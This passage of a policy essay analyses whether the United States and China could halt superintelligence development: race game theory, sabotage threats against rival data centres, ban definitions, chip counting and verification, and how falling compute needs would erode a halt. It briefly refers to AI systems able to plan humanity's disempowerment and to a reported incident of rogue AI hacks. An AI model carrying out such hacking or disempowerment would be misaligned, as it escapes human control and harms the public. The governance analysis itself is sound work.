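China's conduct fits the second reading better. Its 2023 rules require companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public, which is more than American federal law requires. But the rules are largely about political content, and they exempt research that a company keeps to itself, so a Chinese laboratory could train a superintelligence without breaking them. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, publicly named artificial superintelligence as the company's goal, and the government hasn't objected. Alibaba plans to invest 380 billion yuan in its AI and cloud business.

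China also gains influence through diplomacy. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at the Shanghai conference. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its advantage, and argued that further American restrictions would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. These writers, much like Trump, see AI as a contest.

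So each government treats part of the danger as shared. Both want warning of accidents, and neither wants the other's software to start a war by mistake. But neither has said that a superintelligence built by its own side would threaten its own people. Bessent came close to the opposite view when he told CNBC that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which people were already using in cyberattacks. A lead can reduce the danger from cyberattacks but not from loss of control, because loss of control harms the winner too. As long as leaders think mainly about dangers like cyberattacks, they will believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true value of p.

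Chinese leaders may be more or less worried about AI in private than they are in public. An authoritarian party has its own reason to fear technology it can't control, and it could stop its companies from developing AI without a vote. But it faces less pressure from its citizens to do so, as they were far more optimistic about AI than Americans were in the Ipsos poll.

### Whether the American lead makes a halt easier

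A country that is ahead has more to lose from a halt. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning the race, with the other figures unchanged from the two-state game. At a 20% risk, racing is worth 12 to the leader and −52 to the follower. Both still prefer a joint halt, worth 60 to each, but the leader needs to be at least 64% sure that the follower will stop before it stops too, while the follower needs to be only 17% sure of the leader. If the risk is below about 8%, the leader prefers the race even to a halt that nobody could break.

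That matches the current situation, in which Xi asks for coordination and Trump resists it. It also suggests some caution about Xi's motives, since a country that is behind gives up little by calling for restraint. If Chinese models overtook American ones, the two governments might switch positions on shared rules.

The country that is behind also has reason to object, because a halt would keep it behind. China would have to accept older models and fewer advanced chips than its rival for as long as the halt lasted, and it might suspect that this was the purpose. American officials tightened the limits on China's access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which can't have eased that suspicion. The consultant George Chen thought both sides might prefer to build trust by starting with something easier, such as farm trade (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as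 trade, tech disputes linger*).

A lead makes it easier to slow down. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the front-runner uses its lead to take more safety precautions. A country six months ahead could in principle spend most of those months on testing, but that would use up most of its lead and make the race closer.

The nuclear record mostly supports the view that one country's lead makes it harder to agree on limits. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which shows that a leading country can offer restraint. But the United States meant to keep its bombs until inspections were working, and the Soviet Union, which was developing its own, refused. The first treaty to limit the two countries' missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

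The odds of a halt depend on whether China would join after an American government had decided to stop. Trump's present refusal makes Washington the larger obstacle for now, but it is little evidence of what China would do in that case. A president who wanted a halt would offer China relief from a race it is more likely to lose, and would presumably be acting on evidence that had also frightened Chinese scientists. China would then be more likely than not to agree, with a probability of perhaps 60%, if each side could check on the other, but the probability would be much lower if they could not.

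### A halt by threat

Rivalry might also stop development even if no state agreed to stop. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that saw a rival nearing superintelligence would fear being at that rival's mercy and would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if that failed, by bombing data centres. Because each side would expect this, neither would race to build superintelligence.

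A threat to attack a rival's AI projects changes the payoffs of the two-state game, because a state can no longer win by racing while the other holds back. The threat requires no trust and very little agreement about the danger of losing control, since fear of the rival is enough. But each side must be able to see what the other is doing and recognise the last safe moment to act. AI has advanced in small steps without an obvious threshold, so a government might strike too late or attack a harmless project. An attack on data centres in China or the United States could also start a war. The threat is more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a substitute for an agreement.

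### Third countries and the United Nations

Most countries have no frontier AI company, so they share the risk of a catastrophe but have little chance of winning the race. In game-theoretic terms, they should want a halt more than either rival does, but few of their governments have asked for one.

The UN has begun to discuss AI, but not whether to stop it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to assess scientific evidence and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can make binding rules. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American officials had told the UN in September 2025 that they rejected central control of AI by international bodies. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China each have a veto.

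A scientific panel could still affect the outcome. Two leaders who disagree about p can't get out of the race even if one of them is badly frightened, and neither will trust the other's estimate. Both might find it easier to accept an assessment by scientists from many countries. It is unlikely to persuade a president who thinks the warnings come from "negative forces", but his successor could use it.

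Smaller states could also sign a ban without the great powers, as they did with nuclear weapons in 2017. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined that treaty, and a similar one on superintelligence would bind almost nobody who could build it. It would become useful later, if the United States and China considered stopping. They would worry about the next country to catch up, which Scher and colleagues estimate might take only a couple of years. Other states' existing promises not to build superintelligence would remove one of the rivals' reasons for refusing to stop.

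Some middle powers have more leverage because Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese companies make chips or chip-making equipment that neither rival can easily replace. So far, these governments have used that leverage mostly at Washington's request, and all four depend on American protection.

They could instead build a frontier laboratory of their own, as some European politicians wanted after the June block on Anthropic's models. That would make them less dependent on the United States, but it would also add a team to the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to three raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67% when the teams are fully hostile to each other and no team's capabilities are known.

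## Whether a ban could be defined, enforced and kept

If the United States and China both wanted a halt, they would have to define what it forbids in terms an inspector could apply to a particular model or data centre. They could forbid AI above some level of ability, training above some amount of computing, data centres above some size, or certain kinds of research.

### A limit on ability

The Sanders–Casar bill bans AI based on what it can do. Sanders and Casar's summary counts as superintelligence any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably meets that description already. It can finish software tasks that take a person a working week and solve puzzles it has never seen. Its weakness at tasks that require judgment wouldn't exempt it, because the description doesn't require a system to match people at every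 task.

The summary also covers systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. Astra did far better on ARC Prize's puzzles when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning, and a change like that is easy to make. A prosecutor could also quote OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said on the day of the release that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios.

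According to Stan's report of the bill's text, it covers systems that outperform people in most domains. Astra may fall short of that, and OpenAI's lawyers would have many grounds to argue that it does. The choice between two similar phrases could therefore decide whether Congress bans a product already on sale or only a future danger.

The second part of the definition covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes undermining the American government. Nobody can safely test that ability from start to finish, so regulators would have to test separate skills, such as hacking and deception, and guess whether together they would be enough.

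Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which marks the same difference anywhere on its scale. This is a bigger problem for limiting how fast AI improves than for a ban, which needs only a threshold. But people would still have to agree on which models are above the threshold, and the answer can depend on the tests they use. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that some Claude models did better at coding than their overall score predicted, and worse at a test that uses images.

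Regulators also can't test a model until it exists, so they may find that a superintelligence exceeds a limit on ability only after someone has built it. Drafters tend to leave gaps in laws, too. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) found that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI incident, although many people would expect an AI safety law to cover that kind of event.

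### Limits on computing, buildings and research

A limit on training compute is easier to write into law because a company can calculate its compute before training starts. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, and the Sanders–Casar pause would apply from 10^25. A Claude model trained this year with, say, 5 × 10^25 operations would break both rules. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that used about 4 × 10^24 operations, would break only the stricter one.

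David Sacks objects that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he said it was about 100 times below the level of leading models and worried that it would burden smaller developers. Four days later, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. A limit high enough to exempt small companies by a wide margin would therefore also exempt some of the best models in the world.

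A compute limit can also miss work done outside the final training run. If a company uses a large model to write training material for a small one, the small model gains ability that its own operation count doesn't reflect. Ho and colleagues left such models out of their efficiency estimates for that reason.

Buildings are the easiest target for a ban to monitor. Sanders's earlier bill, the data-centre moratorium, would stop construction of new AI data centres. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) defines these partly by size, as sites with a peak load above 20 megawatts and either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. But a site just under that limit could still power about 14,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which could perform 10^25 operations in three weeks. The definition also includes any site used to develop or run AI "at scale", which might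 close that gap if the term were defined. That wording would also cover sites that only run existing models for customers.

A ban on research has the least clear boundary. Scher and colleagues want to stop work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, while allowing AI for particular uses. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, tested it mainly on translating English into German and French, so officials would probably have classed the work as a permitted use. The existence of a present-day Claude model wouldn't break a research ban, but an engineer would break it by asking the model for a better training method. To an outsider, that request would look like any other.

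A practical treaty would probably set a legal limit on compute, with monitoring of buildings to find violators and tests to catch AI systems with unexpected abilities. Most enforcement proposals start with compute because it requires hardware that inspectors can count.

### Counting the chips

Nearly all advanced AI chips outside China come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and on memory chips from three suppliers, two of them South Korean. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could record almost every new chip as it left. They would also need access to factories in China, which makes its own AI chips.

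Governments would then register each chip and require owners to report where it is. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues propose finding them through sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, intelligence work, surprise inspections and informants. They don't trust voluntary declarations, since each government would assume the other was hiding chips. Smuggling gives both governments grounds for suspicion. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

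Under the draft, no one could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s can perform roughly 2 × 10^23 operations a year. The draft requires approval at 10^22 operations, which they would pass in less than three weeks. They would need about five years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24.

The most detailed alternative to the MIRI draft is Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) gives a target of tracking 98.5% of chips.

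Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of missing chips rather than their share. If the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000, which together could perform 10^26 operations in about ten days. They would have to be in one place or closely connected, and would draw over 400 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and grid operators. A secret project with 10,000 chips would need only about 14 megawatts, as much as a large factory, and could perform 10^26 operations in about ten months.

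Rodriguez and Cox think a project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the legal ones. That is reassuring under Plan A, in which the legal projects continue for most of the period and stay ahead. Under a full halt there would be no legal projects, so a small hidden project could take the lead even if it progressed slowly.

### Checking what the chips do

An inspector can't tell what a chip is doing from its location alone. Scher and colleagues would restrict training but permit inference (running a finished model for its users), and the same chips do both. They would first give inspectors constant physical access, and later build tamper-resistant controls into the chips.

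*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proposes a way to check a data centre by monitoring its connection to the outside world. An inspector's device records a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short code computed from data, and almost any change to the data changes the code. The owner later has to show that the work it declared matches the recorded hashes, which it shouldn't if the chips were secretly doing something else. The inspector doesn't have to trust the owner's chips, but the method can't detect a data centre that nobody declared.

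| Tool | What it could do | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory records and export licences | Count new chips | Partly in use, but smuggling continues |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Find large sites | In use, but weak against small sites |
| Resident inspectors | Check declared sites | Available, but no treaty lets them in |
| Traffic fingerprints | Check declared work | A published method |
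| Controls built into chips | Tell training from inference | Early development |
| Monitoring of home computers | Find training on consumer chips | Nobody knows whether it is possible |

Plan A assumes that the missing technology would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first equipment would cost under $10 billion and add 0.1–1% to the price of a new data centre. That is small compared with what the industry spends, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

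Engineering studies tend to leave out the politics. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, deliberately excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and it doesn't cover consumer graphics chips. A government that let foreign inspectors into its data centres would expose military and commercial secrets. Chinese and Western researchers wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) together, and they think verification could widen the range of risks on which the US and China cooperate.

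Informants could expose secret projects that the instruments miss. Such a project needs engineers, electricians and managers, and any of them might talk, though most of the Soviet germ-weapons programme stayed secret until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Rewards would help. The American securities regulator already pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, and a similar scheme for AI could offer asylum as well as money.

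None of this physically prevents a government from breaking the agreement openly. Under the MIRI draft, other states would respond to an open breach with diplomacy, then sanctions, and then whatever means they have to disrupt the project. But a country with a million H100s that expelled the inspectors could in principle perform 10^26 operations in three days, while sanctions usually take months or years to hurt. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the chips and the factories, so that a defector might need a decade to rebuild. They chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI.

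*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, which supports the plan, considers a breakdown of the deal a larger and more neglected risk than secret projects. It suggests preparing "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapsed. That would remove much of the reward for leaving, but it would also require putting expensive equipment where a rival can reach it.

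### How a fixed limit weakens

As methods and training data improve, a limit of 10^24 operations permits more ability every year.

Ho and colleagues estimated the speed of this by first putting 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

C = k × log F + b

where C is a model's ability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of the methods. Within a family of models built the same way, b stays constant, so comparing the large and small members gives k. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted the same C could therefore lower log F by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. Since these are natural logarithms, F falls by a factor of e^1.77, which is about six.

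The six is a rough figure. One LLaMA family implied a factor of 4 a year and another a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of three. The difference matters a great deal after a few years, as it does with compound interest. For an ability that takes 10^26 operations today:

| Years from now | Sixfold gains | Threefold gains |
|---|---|---|
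| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^23 |

With sixfold gains, such a model would fall below the Sanders–Casar level in about 15 months and below the MIRI limit in about two and a half years. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The allowance of 16 chips would shrink to a single chip in about 18 months with sixfold gains, or two and a half years with threefold gains. Computing per dollar also rises about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so a sixfold fall in operations would mean nearly an eightfold fall in cost.

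Kaplan's disclosure suggests that training a frontier model already takes less compute than people had assumed. The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A makes improvements in AI methods public, on the assumption that inspectors watch every group of chips large enough to use them dangerously. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 operations, a smaller hidden site can train one. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long as expected in the plan.

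Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan was describing most Claude models, so the strongest ones could have needed more. He guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26. But he had made a similar guess about some of the smaller Opus models and now thought it too high. Even if he is right about Fable, a factor of three amounts to only about seven months at the sixfold rate.

Perplexity, the measure OpenAI proposed for pacing, wouldn't weaken in this way, because a method that made a model better at predicting text would show up in the model's score. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred it to compute for that reason. But it has the faults Kaplan listed, and an inspector can measure it only on a model that somebody has admitted to training.

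### Banning the research

If better methods defeat a limit on compute, one answer is to restrict the search for them. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make a halt last. They worry about sudden advances as well as the average rate of progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, and a second discovery of that size could come without warning. An approach unlike today's neural networks might need so little computing that counting chips would be useless.

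Enforcement would rely on intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for informants. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only methods from an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. The list is probably the most practical of these measures, because it gives inspectors something definite to check.

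Enforcing a ban would restrict freedom considerably. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that no law can stop a scientist from thinking about algorithms in private, and proposes that police track down underground networks that share results. Police can do that only by monitoring whom researchers talk to and what they send one another.

Suppose officials screen 20,000 researchers with interviews that catch 90% of violators and wrongly flag 5% of everyone else. If 20 people are breaking the law, the interviews would flag 18 of them and about 1,000 innocent people. Officials would have to search the homes and computers of everyone flagged or let most of the violators go. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that others could misuse such mechanisms, and that research on verification could help people evade detection.

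American courts might also object to a ban. The closest precedent is nuclear secrecy, under which some information about weapons is secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government used that law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after six months, when a newspaper published similar information. In 1999 an appeals panel held that the First Amendment protected encryption code as speech, but the full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case and never decided it. A ban on AI research would restrict far more people than nuclear secrecy does, and much of the information it would hide is already in textbooks.

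Without a research ban, however, governments might have to watch home computers as well, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and are certain isn't desirable. Governments may therefore have to watch tens of thousands of specialists now to avoid having to watch everybody later.

### Whether a halt would slow the research anyway

The case for a research ban assumes that methods would keep improving at their recent speed, but they might not, because a halt would remove much of the incentive to improve them. Companies would have little reason to pay thousands of people to make training more efficient if they couldn't legally train anything large.

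A halt would also deprive researchers of the large experiments they need to find out what works. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, writes that many improvements help little in small models and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Davidson thinks this makes little difference to companies that keep training large models. It would matter more under a halt, because someone limited to small experiments might discard such a technique as useless. A secret project with few chips would also gain less from it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the rate of progress may vary with scale, but they lacked the data to test this.

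Existing models make a halt harder to maintain, because people who are allowed to keep using them could ask them for better algorithms. METR thinks AI's help with research already explains most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that once a model could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Their draft mostly doesn't control use, but by late 2026 it probably needs to, at least for the strongest models. Such controls would make a halt more intrusive and take away some of the AI that its supporters promised people could keep.

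A worldwide halt would probably reduce the yearly gain from a factor of six to between 1.5 and 3, even without a research ban. With a research ban that most people obeyed, the gain might be around 1.2. Both figures are guesses, because no government has ever tried to stop a field of this size.

### How long a halt might hold

If a superintelligence would take X operations with today's methods, the largest run that can escape the authorities is L, and the number of operations needed falls by a factor of g each year, then

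years until a violator could build it = log(X/L) ÷ log(g)

Nobody knows X. With L at the MIRI limit of 10^24, the formula gives these times in years:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | X = 10^26 | X = 10^28 | X = 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, as Ho and colleagues estimate | 2.6 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| 3, the older estimate | 4.2 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| 1.5, if a halt slows research | 11 | 23 | 34 |
| 1.2, if a research ban mostly works | 25 | 51 | 76 |

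A hidden site that could reach 10^26 operations would move every figure one column to the right and leave no time in the first column. Finding hidden sites therefore adds a few years if methods are improving quickly and decades if they are improving slowly. The first column may be too pessimistic, because companies have already trained models with about 10^26 operations and none is a superintelligence. But the right further training might make a model of that size much more capable, so the first column can't be ruled out.

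AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a middle course, Plan A, in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is offered as a recommendation, not a forecast. It assumes about ten years before someone could assemble a dangerous amount of untrackable computing power. Based on the table, ten years seems achievable if a halt slows research, but optimistic if it doesn't.

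An agreement can also end because a member leaves. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted from 1972 to 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty from 1987 to 2019. Both ended when the United States openly withdrew, in the second case after accusing Russia of cheating. Two treaties that each lasted about thirty years suggest a risk of around 3% a year that such a treaty will end. At that rate, a treaty has a 74% chance of lasting ten years and a 54% chance of lasting twenty. An AI agreement might do worse, since the reward for leaving would grow as AI methods improved.

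Suppose both governments have signed and are frightened enough to inspect each other seriously. A halt that limits research as well as chips has perhaps an 80% chance of surviving technical progress for ten years and a 50% chance for twenty. Multiplying these by the chance that nobody withdraws gives the halt about a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a little over a 25% chance of lasting twenty. A halt that limits only compute probably has less than a 20% chance of lasting ten years. All of these figures would be lower if one government had joined only under pressure, because the inspectors would depend on officials who hoped they would find nothing.
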